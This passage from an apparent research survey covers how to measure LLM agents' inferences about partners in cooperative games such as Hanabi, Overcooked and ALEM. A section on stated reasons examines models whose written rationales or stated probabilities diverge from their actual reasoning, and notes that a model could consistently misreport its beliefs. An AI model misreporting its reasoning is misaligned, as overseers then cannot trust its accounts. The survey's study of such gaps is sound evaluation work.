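| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% |
| Copies the model's last move (tit for tat) | 49% | 51% |
| Chooses at random | 0% | 26% |
| Cooperates until the model defects, then always defects | 10% | 21% |

The last script behaves exactly like unconditional cooperation until the model defects. No player could tell the two apart before then, so part of the low score comes from missing evidence. Tit for tat becomes harder to recognise once both players keep defecting, because it then looks like a script that always defects, and the average probability the model assigned to the right answer fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten.

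But the model also made real errors. In 94.6% of the rounds against tit for tat where its final answer was wrong, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. The result of a probe can therefore depend on when the researcher asks.

The study also shows why a good move doesn't prove good inference. The model identified the random opponent only 26% of the time, yet gave the best action a probability of 87%. The best action was to defect, which the model tended to do whenever it was unsure. These results come from one fairly small model in a mixed-motive game, so they are weak evidence of how stronger models would perform in a kitchen game.

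*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) also tests how newer models respond to partners, though in workplace scenarios rather than a game. In each scenario, a model decides whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. Chu and Huang specified the partner's behaviour completely, so they could calculate the best choice. In 36 pairs of scenarios, the model's own past actions stayed the same while the evidence about the partner, or the process behind it, changed. The best choice changed in 31 pairs and stayed the same in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed or kept their choices as they should in all 36 pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol also made the best choice every time.

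Recent models can evidently respond to evidence about a partner when the prompt explains how the partner works. In Hanabi or Overcooked, a player has to infer this from the partner's behaviour, so the same models could still do badly. Running these paired histories inside a game would be a useful next step.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

Liang and colleagues treat the hinter's stated rationale as its true intention, but a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice. Their reply format puts the move before the rationale. The model reasons before it replies, but the rationale it writes may not match that reasoning.

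A researcher can check whether an agent's stated reason decided its move by changing the fact the reason depends on. Suppose Ana says she gave the hint because Ben could play his red 1. The researcher can rerun her turn several times with another red 1 already on the table, so that Ben's is no longer playable. If she gives the same hint just as often and still says Ben should play the card, her stated reason probably didn't decide the move.

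Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested written reasoning more directly by deleting one sentence at a time and measuring how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. In one game, deleting the sentence in which the model noticed that its opponent nearly always cooperated affected the later sentences that identified the opponent. The written reasoning therefore had some influence on the model's conclusion, but it was incomplete. The researchers also decoded the model's internal activations and found words related to punishment in many rounds where the written reasoning never mentioned it.

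A model's answers can also understate what it has inferred. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared three open models' answers about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or card, with what a simple statistical probe could read from the models' internal activations. The probe was more accurate in four of five tasks. The researchers trained the probe on the correct answers, so it may have picked up information that the models never used. As a check, they applied the same type of probe to the raw game history, and in most cases it was less accurate. An agent that answers a question about its partner wrongly may therefore still hold some of the right information.

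For models whose activations are not available, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, offer a test that needs only stated probabilities and decisions. If a stated probability $p$ contains everything the agent knows about the hidden fact $\theta$, then its action $a$ should add no further information about that fact:

$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

In Overcooked, a researcher could collect all the moments when an agent's answer gives a 70% chance that its partner is heading for the left pot. If, among these moments, the agent prepares for the left pot more often when the partner is going there, its actions reflect information about the partner's intention that its answer doesn't.

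The researchers tried this on medical diagnosis with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. But for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by only about 5% to 6% on average, compared with 15% for Llama. Stated probabilities were therefore a fair but incomplete summary of what the stronger models knew. The same may not hold in a game, but the test would be easy to run there. Passing it would not prove that an answer is sincere, since a capable model could misreport its beliefs consistently.

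### Can the judge be trusted?

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the judge's reasoning ability. They don't name the judge model or report a comparison with human ratings. A judge may give two statements a high score because their wording is similar, which is likely when copies of one model write both. It may also miss a small difference that matters a lot in Hanabi, such as the one between "play this card" and "play this card after Cleo's turn".

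The simplest remedy is to do without a judge. Sivakumaran and colleagues could mark their questions automatically because both players chose from the same list, much as *LLM-Coordination* does with its multiple-choice questions. In Hanabi, the list might include "play this card now", "keep this card" and "wait for another player". However, fixed options may suggest an interpretation the agent would not have thought of by itself.

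If free-text answers are necessary, people should rate a random sample without knowing which model wrote each answer, and the researchers should report how often the model judge agrees with those ratings. A second judge from another model family can reveal some errors, but both judges may make the same mistakes.

### Does asking change how the agent plays?

Asking an agent about its partner can make it consider something it would otherwise have ignored. In the Hanabi benchmark, the prompt even tells the receiver to base its move on the interpretation it has just given. Without a comparison condition that omits the questions, researchers cannot tell how much they changed the scores. *Position* (2024) describes social prompting, a method that uses this effect deliberately by putting the agent's own prediction into the prompt before it chooses a move.

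The effect of asking an agent to reason about its partner varies. In the study by Agashe and colleagues, asking GPT-4-turbo to interpret its partner's last move raised its Hanabi score by 3 points, although that step also supplied new information. When Sivakumaran and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to think about its partner's goals, its average Overcooked score rose by just 1.7 points, and its score in the Cramped Room layout fell from 90.0 to 86.7.

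This problem is easier to avoid with software agents than with people. The researcher can copy the agent's conversation at the moment of interest, ask the copy the question, and let the original agent continue playing without seeing the question. Yamin and colleagues likewise asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations.

The copy's answer shows what the agent can work out when asked, but the agent still playing may never have considered the question.

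## Measuring whether the agent acts on what it infers

An agent can predict its partner correctly and then fail to act on the prediction. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues had language models play rock, paper, scissors for 100 rounds against a program that always made the same move. The models soon predicted that move almost every time. They could have won nearly every remaining round, but they kept choosing rock, paper and scissors about equally often.

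### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer and colleagues argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken because they measure only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others. They define an agent's literal error over $T$ rounds as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{literal}} = \mathbb{D}\big(\phi(a_1,\dots,a_T),\ \phi(\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_T)\big)$$

where $a_t$ is what the partner did, $\hat a_t$ is what the agent predicted and $\mathbb{D}$ is a measure of distance. The function $\phi$ can turn actions into something more abstract, such as subtasks or intentions. In the experiments, the error is simply the percentage of wrong predictions.

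They measure how far an agent falls short of functional theory of mind, or adapting to its partner, as regret:

$$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^* - r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's reward in round $t$, and $r_t^*$ is the reward it would get from the best response to this partner. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, so an agent that chooses at random against the fixed opponent has an average regret of 1 point per round.

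They also calculated the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best response to the model's predictions. If this player does well and the model does badly, poor prediction can't be the reason for the model's bad results.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
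| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The program in the last row keeps a table of past results and contains no language model. Llama-2 70B predicted almost as well as this program but played at about chance level.

Mixtral did the same in a coordination game where two players score only if they choose the same option, though each prefers a different one. It predicted 97.3% of its partner's choices, yet its regret was 2.06 points a round, compared with 0.22 for a player following its predictions. Putting the prediction into the prompt before Mixtral chose left its regret at 2.08. Llama-3 70B barely improved even when the prompt gave it the partner's actual next choice, with a regret of 1.34 instead of 1.39. (Qwen3-8B did benefit from this kind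 of information in the Overcooked test by Sivakumaran and colleagues, so the result doesn't hold for every model and game.)

Prompt length caused some of the trouble. In the prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3's regret was 0.77 when it was given its partner's next move and told to maximise its reward. Removing either the payoff table or the record of past rounds from the prompt cut this to between 0.2 and 0.25. Regret is also a questionable measure in that game, because it counts cooperating with a partner who always cooperates as a mistake, since the agent gets 8 points for cooperating and 10 for defecting.

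The literal scores depend heavily on how the researcher asks. The accuracies above 90% come from comparing the probabilities a model gave to each possible continuation of the game record. Mixtral's accuracy in rock, paper, scissors fell to 59.6% when it had to write its prediction as an answer, and to 33.5%, which is chance, when it reasoned step by step first. After fifty lines in which the other player chose rock, a model can continue the pattern without thinking about the player. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between two ways of using a model, rather than the difference between understanding a partner and acting on that understanding.

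The distilled DeepSeek model had the opposite problem, since it played better than it would have by following its predictions. But with a tit-for-tat partner in the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted 88.9% of moves correctly and still had a regret of 4.8 points a round. Following its predictions would have reduced that to 0.9. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* also calls this failure to act on predictions the knowing-doing gap, and attributes it to inconsistency between a model's verbal predictions and its actions.

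In a game as complex as Hanabi, nobody knows the best response to a given partner. Riemer and colleagues suggest using the team's score instead. If all the agents have the same partner, the score ranks them in the same order as a comparison with the best response would. They would measure literal theory of mind in Hanabi by the agent's beliefs about its own cards.

### Why prediction is still worth measuring

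A functional score can't show why an agent did badly. In a cooking game, an agent that fetches a second dish may have thought its partner was fetching onions, or it may have known its partner was fetching a dish and fetched another anyway. Better inference would help only in the first case, so a researcher needs the agent's prediction of its partner's action to tell the two cases apart.

People sometimes want only a prediction from a model. A manager might ask how a supplier will respond to an offer and then decide what to do. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind can be enough in such cases, but argue that people would usually find a recommended action useful as well.

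Some wrong predictions matter more than others. If an agent should wash plates whether its partner is fetching rice or mushrooms, confusing the two does no harm. But if the agent thinks its partner is fetching rice when the partner is actually washing plates, both cooks could end up at the same sink. A researcher can report accuracy separately for the moments when the partner's intention changes the agent's best response.

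### Testing both abilities on the same tasks

Most of the models in those experiments date from 2023 and 2024. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones in a simulated house, where agents have private information and can send only a few messages. A task might require one agent to open a fridge in a room that another can't enter. The functional measure is whether the agents complete the physical task. For the literal measure, the researchers asked each agent at the end what another agent knew, such as whether it thought the fridge was open. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when every agent had all the private information, which excludes tasks that are too hard for other reasons.

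On the hard tasks, no model succeeded at any task in all three attempts, while the models averaged 45% on the questions. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the 45% appears to be an average over single attempts. The table uses single attempts for both measures and includes four of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions |
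|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

The gap is still large on the hard tasks, but on the standard ones both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering. All four models answered more questions correctly on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, so the hard tasks evidently had easier questions. Subtracting one percentage from the other is therefore not a good way to measure the gap. Regret avoids this problem by putting predictions and actions on the same scale.

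Completion rates are also lower because the program that wrote the hard tasks worked mostly from examples that models, including GPT-5.4, had already failed. The failures are still informative, because in 93% of those the researchers examined, agents had coordinated badly over who knew what, for example by withholding information or ignoring what a partner was unable to do.

### When the partner changes plan

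An agent may act on its first estimate of a partner and then fail to revise it. To test this, a researcher can script a partner cook who fetches onions until step 60 and then switches to dishes. The agent has been fetching dishes, so it should change to another task. Suppose that by step 63 a copy of the agent, when asked, answers that the partner is fetching dishes, but the agent keeps fetching dishes until step 80. The agent took 3 steps to notice the change and another 17 to act on it.

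The test also needs games in which the partner pauses or takes a detour but keeps the same plan. Without them, an agent that drops its task whenever the partner moves oddly would wrongly appear to be responding to the partner's intentions.

Researchers have run related tests on agents trained by other methods. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) replaced the agent's partner halfway through an Overcooked game with one that used a different strategy. A version of the trained agent that could not revise its belief scored noticeably lower in the second half. In *CooT* (2025), the agent played several games with one partner, then switched to another with a different preference, such as standing still or avoiding dishes. It needed 3.67 games on average, and never more than six, to score as well as it did with the new partner when there was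 no switch. This test measures adaptation between games, so it can't show how quickly an agent would react within one.

### Hypothetical Minds

An early LLM agent for this problem came from Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*. The agent, built on GPT-4, writes several guesses about another player's strategy in plain language and uses each guess to predict what the player will do next. It then updates the value $V$ of each guess:

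$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent bases its plans on a guess while the guess's value is at least 0.7. A guess that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to reach that threshold, ending at 0.76. A single wrong prediction then drops it to 0.23, and it needs three more correct ones to recover.

In a version of rock, paper, scissors where players walk around collecting resources, the agent's rewards were near zero or negative while it gathered information, then consistently high after a guess reached the threshold. Aligning games by when this happens is a simple way to check that an agent's inferences affect its results. In a cooking game, the agent scored more than the other LLM agents and the trained agents in every scenario, and its lead was clearest when its partner was competent. However, Cross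 and colleagues ran only five games per scenario, and a trained agent earned more overall in the prisoner's dilemma.

Because the guesses are in ordinary language, nobody has to list the possible strategies beforehand. But the agent makes up to eight model calls each time it considers another player, until a guess proves reliable.

### BayesBeliefAgent

Goel and colleagues focus on when an agent should abandon its current task. Their agent, BayesBeliefAgent, works in a kitchen based on Overcooked where two cooks make steak or mushroom burritos. GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 chooses one of 27 skills, such as picking up rice, and an ordinary program carries it out. A skill normally continues until the agent completes it, can no longer do it or runs out of time. The agent may therefore continue a skill even if it learns halfway through that its partner is doing the same job.

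Letting the model choose skills instead of individual movements keeps researchers from mistaking clumsy movement for a failure to adapt. *NestRL* (2026), which tests GPT-6.1 Sol in Overcooked, also uses skills, because models that had to choose each movement often failed even at tasks for one cook. It prompts the model to predict the partner's intention and give a plan in the same reply, so a researcher can score both at every decision.

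BayesBeliefAgent keeps a probability for each skill that its partner $j$ might be carrying out. It starts from the skills the partner seems to have completed so far:

$$b_{t'}(\psi) = \frac{C(\psi)+1}{\sum_{\psi'}\big(C(\psi')+1\big)}$$

$C(\psi)$ is the number of times the partner has completed skill $\psi$. Adding 1 keeps an unseen skill from having a probability of zero. The agent then multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the partner's recent actions under that skill:

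$$b_t(\psi) \propto b_{t'}(\psi)\prod_{l=t'+1}^{t}\pi^i_{\text{low}}\big(a_l^j \mid \tau_l^i, \psi\big)$$

The function $\pi^i_{\text{low}}$ gives the probability that the agent itself would take action $a_l^j$ if it were carrying out skill $\psi$, given everything it has observed, $\tau_l^i$. A small program calculates this without calling the language model.

Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its partner is fetching an onion and a 20% chance of a dish. The partner takes three steps towards the dishes. Each step has a probability of 0.2 if the partner wants an onion and 0.7 if it wants a dish.

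| | Fetch onion | Fetch dish |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of the three steps | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 0.7³ = 0.343 |
| Product | 0.0064 | 0.0686 |
| Probability after | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Before updating, the agent tests whether the new evidence contradicts its current best estimate $\hat\psi$:

$$\ell_t = \prod_l \pi^i_{\text{low}}\big(a_l^j \mid \tau_l^i, \hat\psi\big) < 0.04$$

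The three steps have a likelihood of 0.008 under "fetch onion", so they contradict that estimate. This check has to come before the update, because the update would change the best estimate to "fetch dish". The steps have a likelihood of 0.343 under that estimate and don't contradict it.

To avoid reacting to every odd step, the agent interrupts its skill only if four other conditions also hold:

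- Its best estimate has stayed the same for at least three updates.
- It gave that estimate a probability of at least 0.65.
- It is in the middle of a skill.
- At least six steps have passed since its last interruption.

The language model then receives the updated probabilities and chooses a new skill.

The example treats the three steps as one batch. The published algorithm updates the belief after every action, which would give a different result here. The first step has a likelihood of 0.2 under "fetch onion", too high to count as a contradiction, but it reduces the probability of that skill to 0.53. After the second step, "fetch dish" is the best estimate, at 0.75, and the third step fits it. The agent would have changed its estimate without interrupting its task. The method is therefore better suited to abrupt surprises than to evidence that builds up gradually.

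The paper's formula multiplies the likelihoods of up to ten recent actions, but parts of its text describe testing one new action, so anyone reimplementing the test also has to decide how many actions to cover. If ten actions each have a likelihood of 0.7, the product is only 0.028, so a partner doing what the agent expected could trigger an interruption.

### Measuring the belief-action gap

Goel and colleagues use four measures besides the score:

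- **Belief-action gap rate**: how often an agent with a correct estimate of its partner's skill chooses or continues a skill that doesn't complement it.
- **Recovery after contradiction**: how often the agent chooses a complementary skill within three steps of a detected contradiction.
- **Duplicate-skill rate**: how often both cooks pursue the same skill.
- **Replanning efficiency**: how many interruptions the agent needs to reach a given level of coordination, reported as interruptions per game.

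The paper defines the gap rate in two ways. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, has a correct estimate at 70 of them and follows 21 of those 70 with a skill that fits badly. The paper's abstract divides by all decisions:

$$\frac{21}{100} = 21\%$$

Its description of the experiments divides only by decisions with a correct estimate:

$$\frac{21}{70} = 30\%$$

The gap rate better measures whether an agent acts on what it knows when the denominator is correct estimates rather than all decisions. With all decisions in the denominator, an agent can lower its gap rate by misreading its partner more often. The choice of denominator doesn't affect the ranking here, because the agents compared had nearly equal accuracy.

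The researchers used a fixed table to decide which skills complement each other. It groups the skills into six roles, such as preparing rice and assembling burritos, and lists the roles that complement each one. The table doesn't reflect what the kitchen needs at that moment, so starting more rice can count as complementary even if there is already plenty. Passing an object across a counter doesn't complement any role in the table. This is a serious problem in Forced Coordination, where the cooks depend on passing things to each other.

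### Results

The partners were 12 trained agents. Four preferred plating and washing, four preferred chopping and potting, and four preferred fetching mushrooms and rice. Each game lasted 2,400 steps. The comparison agent in the next table is ProAgent, an LLM agent that predicts its partner's intention but doesn't interrupt a skill when the partner changes its plan.

| Layout | Agent | Correct estimates | Gap rate | Recovery within three steps | Duplicate skills |
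|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | BayesBeliefAgent | 79% | 20% | 66% | 15% |
| Open | ProAgent | 78% | 41% | 39% | 30% |
| Ring | BayesBeliefAgent | 71% | 28% | 54% | 23% |
| Ring | ProAgent | 71% | 38% | 43% | 30% |
| Forced Coordination | BayesBeliefAgent | 61% | 42% | 31% | 37% |
| Forced Coordination | ProAgent | 60% | 47% | 26% | 41% |

Both agents knew equally well what their partners were doing, but BayesBeliefAgent made better use of that knowledge, especially in the Open kitchen. The reason is less certain, because elsewhere the paper labels what appear to be the same comparison figures as BayesBeliefAgent with interruptions switched off. If that label is right, the table isolates the effect of interrupting. If the figures come from ProAgent, the prompt could also explain the gain, because BayesBeliefAgent's prompt suggests skills that complement the partner's role and ProAgent's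 doesn't.

The next table gives the average score for each layout across the three groups of partners, with interruptions per game in brackets. The three simple triggers use the same planner and belief prompt as BayesBeliefAgent, but different rules for interrupting. TALENTS and GAMMA are trained by reinforcement learning. All the LLM agents use GPT-4o.

| Agent | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
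|---|---|---|---|
| BayesBeliefAgent | 1,097 (2.3) | 467 (6.1) | 14 (0.5) |
| Interrupt every ten steps | 1,133 (36) | 443 (65) | 12 (78) |
| Interrupt when the partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item | 1,061 (111) | 429 (102) | 15 (8) |
| Interrupt when another language model advises it | 1,094 (84) | 493 (104) | 11 (92) |
| ProAgent | 556 | 248 | 3 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 486 | 284 | 4 |
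| TALENTS | 904 | 1,064 | 42 |
| GAMMA | 747 | 879 | 55 |

The simple triggers scored about as well as BayesBeliefAgent but interrupted far more often. With the plating and washing partners in Open, BayesBeliefAgent averaged 1,533 points with 2 interruptions per game. Interrupting whenever the partner finished a skill or held a relevant item gave 1,510 points with 169 interruptions. The difference in computation is smaller than the difference in interruptions, because a skill can last at most 30 steps and every agent therefore has to call the planner at least 80 times per game.

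The method helped little in Forced Coordination, where every LLM agent did badly and the trained agents weren't much better. With the chopping and potting partners in Open, it scored 337 points, fewer than ProAgent (388) and Hypothetical Minds (369). Turning on interruptions, with everything else unchanged, clearly raised the score in only two of seven comparisons, both in Open, but clearly reduced the gap rate in five. Looking only at scores would therefore miss most of this effect.

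The effect is puzzlingly large, though. With the plating and washing partners in Open, the gap rate was 17% with interruptions and 43% without. Each game has at least 80 decisions, so an average of two interruptions would have improved 17 or more of them. An early interruption might improve the cooks' decisions for a long time afterward, but confirming that would require logs of the decisions before and after each interruption.

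The researchers also varied the thresholds with these partners, and their chosen settings scored best. If they chose those settings using the same games, the score with these partners is somewhat inflated. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 raised the score in three of six Open and Ring comparisons and lowered it in the other three. The planner's choice of skill still seems to be a bottleneck, since better timing can't help much if that choice is poor.

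### A known skill list and a partner like oneself

BayesBeliefAgent can recognise only skills that somebody has listed. If its partner starts clearing a blocked passage and no skill covers this, the agent will still divide all its probability among the listed skills. Adding an "other" skill under which every action is equally likely would let it assign some probability to none of the listed skills fitting. Goel and colleagues suggest learning the skills from data instead.

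The agent also judges its partner's actions by what the agent itself would do. If the agent takes the shortest route to the onions and its partner prefers a longer one, the detour can look like a change of plan. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* that this approach assumes both players have the same abilities and conventions. A person who avoids part of a room may be following a strategy or unable to work there, and the best response depends on which it is.

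They collected 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked and found that people's behaviour often differed substantially from what a planning program produced. Their method infers a partner's abilities by comparing its behaviour with simulated games. It worked much better on these recordings when it compared each person with a range of plausible games instead of a single optimal one. BayesBeliefAgent could estimate its action likelihoods in a similar way, by averaging over several reasonable routes. Goel and colleagues have not yet tested BayesBeliefAgent with people. Because people take detours, such a test would show how often the agent mistakes an unfamiliar habit for a new plan.

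## Measuring collaboration over a long episode

A Hanabi player usually acts on a hint within a turn or two. In a survival game that lasts hundreds of steps, an agent may promise its partner some wood, run from a zombie, and have to remember the promise fifty steps later. An agent can answer every question about its partner correctly and still forget a promise it made, so researchers also need measures that cover a whole episode.

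### What length adds

In a long plan, later actions depend on earlier ones. In ALEM, the survival world built by Tessera and colleagues, agents can make a diamond pickaxe only at a special forge. Building the forge takes ten stone, three iron and two coal, and two agents then have to craft the pickaxe there in the same step. If the team spends its first three iron on armour, it has to find three more before it can build the forge. At least one agent also has to remember what the iron is for, perhaps long after the team agreed on the plan.

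Agents may have to change roles during an episode, because a division of labour that made sense at step 10 can be useless by step 300. ALEM's miner normally makes the pickaxes. If the miner dies, the other two agents have to decide whether to go back and revive it or try to make a pickaxe themselves, with a lower chance of success.

Small mistakes also add up. Suppose a plan has $n$ steps, each works with probability $p$, and a single failure ruins the plan:

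$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

If each step works 95% of the time, a 10-step plan succeeds 60% of the time and a 50-step plan only 8%. But if the team notices and repairs half of its mistakes, which has the same effect as making half as many, each step effectively works 97.5% of the time and the 50-step plan succeeds 28% of the time.

### How ALEM works

Three agents (a warrior, a forager and a miner) explore a world with nine levels. An episode lasts up to 10,000 steps but ends early if all three die. The agents can unlock 93 achievements, from collecting wood to defeating monsters deep underground. In each episode, the game generates new terrain and chooses at random which blocks, monsters and building sites involve coordination, so a team can't rely on a memorised plan.

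A single setting controls how hard it is to coordinate. It doesn't change how many opportunities the world contains.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a lone agent fails at a task that allows solo work but favours teamwork | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that an agent succeeds at another role's task | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Longest time allowed for a handover | 17 steps | 10 steps | 6 steps |

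The harness shows each agent its surroundings, its teammates' positions and health, its legal actions and the last eight turns. It also describes nearby opportunities, such as a tree that needs three agents to act at once, and includes details like which side of the tree the agent is on. The agent replies with one action. It can also send its teammates a message of up to 400 characters and write private notes of up to 1,000 characters.

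The agents therefore have to arrange who will go where and when, but they don't have to discover which tasks need a partner. This makes ALEM a better test of carrying out a shared plan than of reading a partner's unstated intentions.

To check that the extra rules made agents depend on each other, the researchers trained agents in simpler versions of the world and measured how strongly their actions depended on different kinds of information. Dependence on memory rose from 0.36 with a single agent to 0.64 in full ALEM on Easy. Dependence on information about teammates rose from 0.31, in a version with several agents but no roles or joint tasks, to 0.61.

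Achievements are worth up to 217 points for ordinary tasks, called base tasks, and up to 159 for coordination. The researchers report each score as a percentage of its maximum, so the total is

$$\text{Total} = \frac{217 \times \text{Base} + 159 \times \text{Coordination}}{376}$$

Each achievement counts once per episode, whichever agent unlocks it. A team that mines one stone together and then splits up gets the same reward for that achievement as a team that mines fifty together. The coordination score therefore reflects how many kinds of joint task a team has completed rather than how consistently it has worked together.

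### Survival, total reward and coordination

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models without training in the game. Each team was three copies of one model. The table shows some results on Hard, as percentages of the available reward. Gemini's total and the two approximate figures for GPT-5.4 are calculated from other published numbers.

| Player | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
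| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 12 | 4.2 | about 8.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 5.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.6 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Average of the 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Trained agents, 100 million steps of practice | 12.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained agents, one billion steps of practice | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Hand-written program that sees everything | 7.3 | 17.0 | 11.4 |
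| Three people | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

GPT-5.4 has the second-highest total reward among the language models, but nine others score higher on coordination, including the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.4 earned most of its reward from work that an agent can do alone, so a researcher who saw only the total would have picked it as one of the best collaborators.

GPT-5.4 may still be able to coordinate. Each agent is prompted to coordinate, but also to collect as many achievements as possible while staying alive, so the model may have prioritised solo achievements. The researchers didn't analyse its messages, which might have shown whether it proposed joint tasks that failed or seldom proposed any.

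Survival time is no better as a measure of collaboration, because an agent can stay alive for a long time by eating, sleeping and avoiding monsters without helping anybody. Judging by the size of the published logs, Gemini's teams lasted about 1,140 steps on average on Hard and Gemma-4-31B's about 410. The three people stopped after 455 steps, when all of them were still alive. By then they had earned more reward than either model's teams, and almost three times as much as a typical Gemma team.

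Working in a team can also lower a model's score on base tasks. Gemma-4-31B earned 12.8% of the base reward when it played alone, 11.4% with two other agents, 10.1% once the agents had roles, and 7.3% in full ALEM on Hard. The differences between neighbouring versions may be due to chance, but the overall drop is large. Much of the model's trouble came from the added demands of the team, so the 7.3% figure alone could make it look worse at crafting than it is.

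Gemini's coordination score of 17.5% is close to the other players' scores. The people scored 18.9%. The hand-written program scored 17.0%, even though it could see the whole map, controlled all three agents and tested moves in the simulator before making them. The maximum of 100% is evidently far beyond what any of these players can reach, so it isn't a useful standard for judging them.

The human score is only a rough guide, because it comes from one game on Hard. Three of the researchers shared a keyboard and talked freely while they played. They had no practice round, but they had helped design the game. They reached 18.9% in less than half the time that Gemini's teams lasted, and might have gone on to score more.

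The trained agents had different advantages, since they practised in ALEM itself and received the game state as numbers rather than text. Between 100 million and one billion steps of practice, their base score on Hard rose by only 1.4 points, while their coordination score tripled. In a longer run with the best training method, coordination was still improving after three billion steps. *Alem RL Baselines*, from alem-world, offers 120 of the trained agents for download so other researchers can test them under the same conditions. The set covers four training methods, two amounts of practice and three difficulty levels, with five runs of each combination.

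Making coordination harder barely affected the language models' average score, which was 6.6% on Easy, 7.0% on Medium and 6.9% on Hard, because most of the models seldom got far enough for the setting to matter. It does affect a player that can coordinate well, since the hand-written program's coordination score fell from 36.5% to 17.0%.

The type of task mattered more. Handovers were easier than tasks that required agents to act in the same step. On the strictest of those tasks, the next-best models earned 9% of the available reward, half as much as Gemini. Construction was hardest. Agents have to gather materials, craft the right tools, meet at a site and build together or hand the job over in time. Gemini earned 7% of the reward for construction, no other language model earned more than 2%, and the agents with one billion steps of practice earned nothing. Tessera and colleagues suggest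 that agents rarely discover such a long sequence of actions by trial and error, whereas a language model may start with knowledge of it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 came out in February and March 2026, and the researchers tested no Claude models, so these scores don't show what the newest models can do.

### Removing messages, notes and reasoning

Tessera and colleagues removed one part of the harness at a time and replayed the games on Hard to see which parts sustained the collaboration.

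| Condition | Gemini, coordination | Gemini, base | Gemma-4-31B, coordination | Gemma-4-31B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete harness | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Little or no reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Without messages, Gemini lost 70% of its coordination score and Gemma lost 57%, while their base scores changed much less. Agents in this condition can still see where their teammates are but have to guess their intentions from how they move, which is the closest ALEM comes to testing whether agents can read intentions from behaviour. Both models did badly, so their success with the complete harness seems to depend mostly on telling each other what to do.

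The effect of removing notes is less certain. Gemini's coordination score fell by 4.4 points, but its score with the complete harness comes from only ten games and is uncertain by about 4 points either way. Agents without notes still see the last eight turns, so removing notes mainly affects information they need to keep for longer than that.

The researchers turned reasoning off for Gemma but could only reduce it to the lowest setting for Gemini, whose programming interface doesn't allow users to switch it off. The two falls in the last row therefore can't show which model depends more on reasoning. The change also affected how the agents used the rest of the harness. Gemini's notes shrank from 207 characters to 69 on average, while Gemma's grew from 153 to 228 as it began to work through its moves in them. Because removing one part can change what the other parts do, the losses in the table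 don't measure each part's separate contribution to the score.

The researchers then had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, label the agents' messages, notes and reasoning from 2,396 turns across all three difficulty levels. They did not tell it which model had written each text. The table shows how often each kind of content appeared.

| Content | Gemini | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about what a teammate wants, knows or will do | 67% | 68% |
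| Messages that coordinate timing | 36% | 22% |
| Messages that give a teammate a task | 41% | 31% |
| Notes with a plan of at least two future steps | 69% | 33% |
| Notes with a plan for what to do if something goes wrong | 18% | 4% |
| Notes of what a teammate has agreed to do | 4% | 2% |

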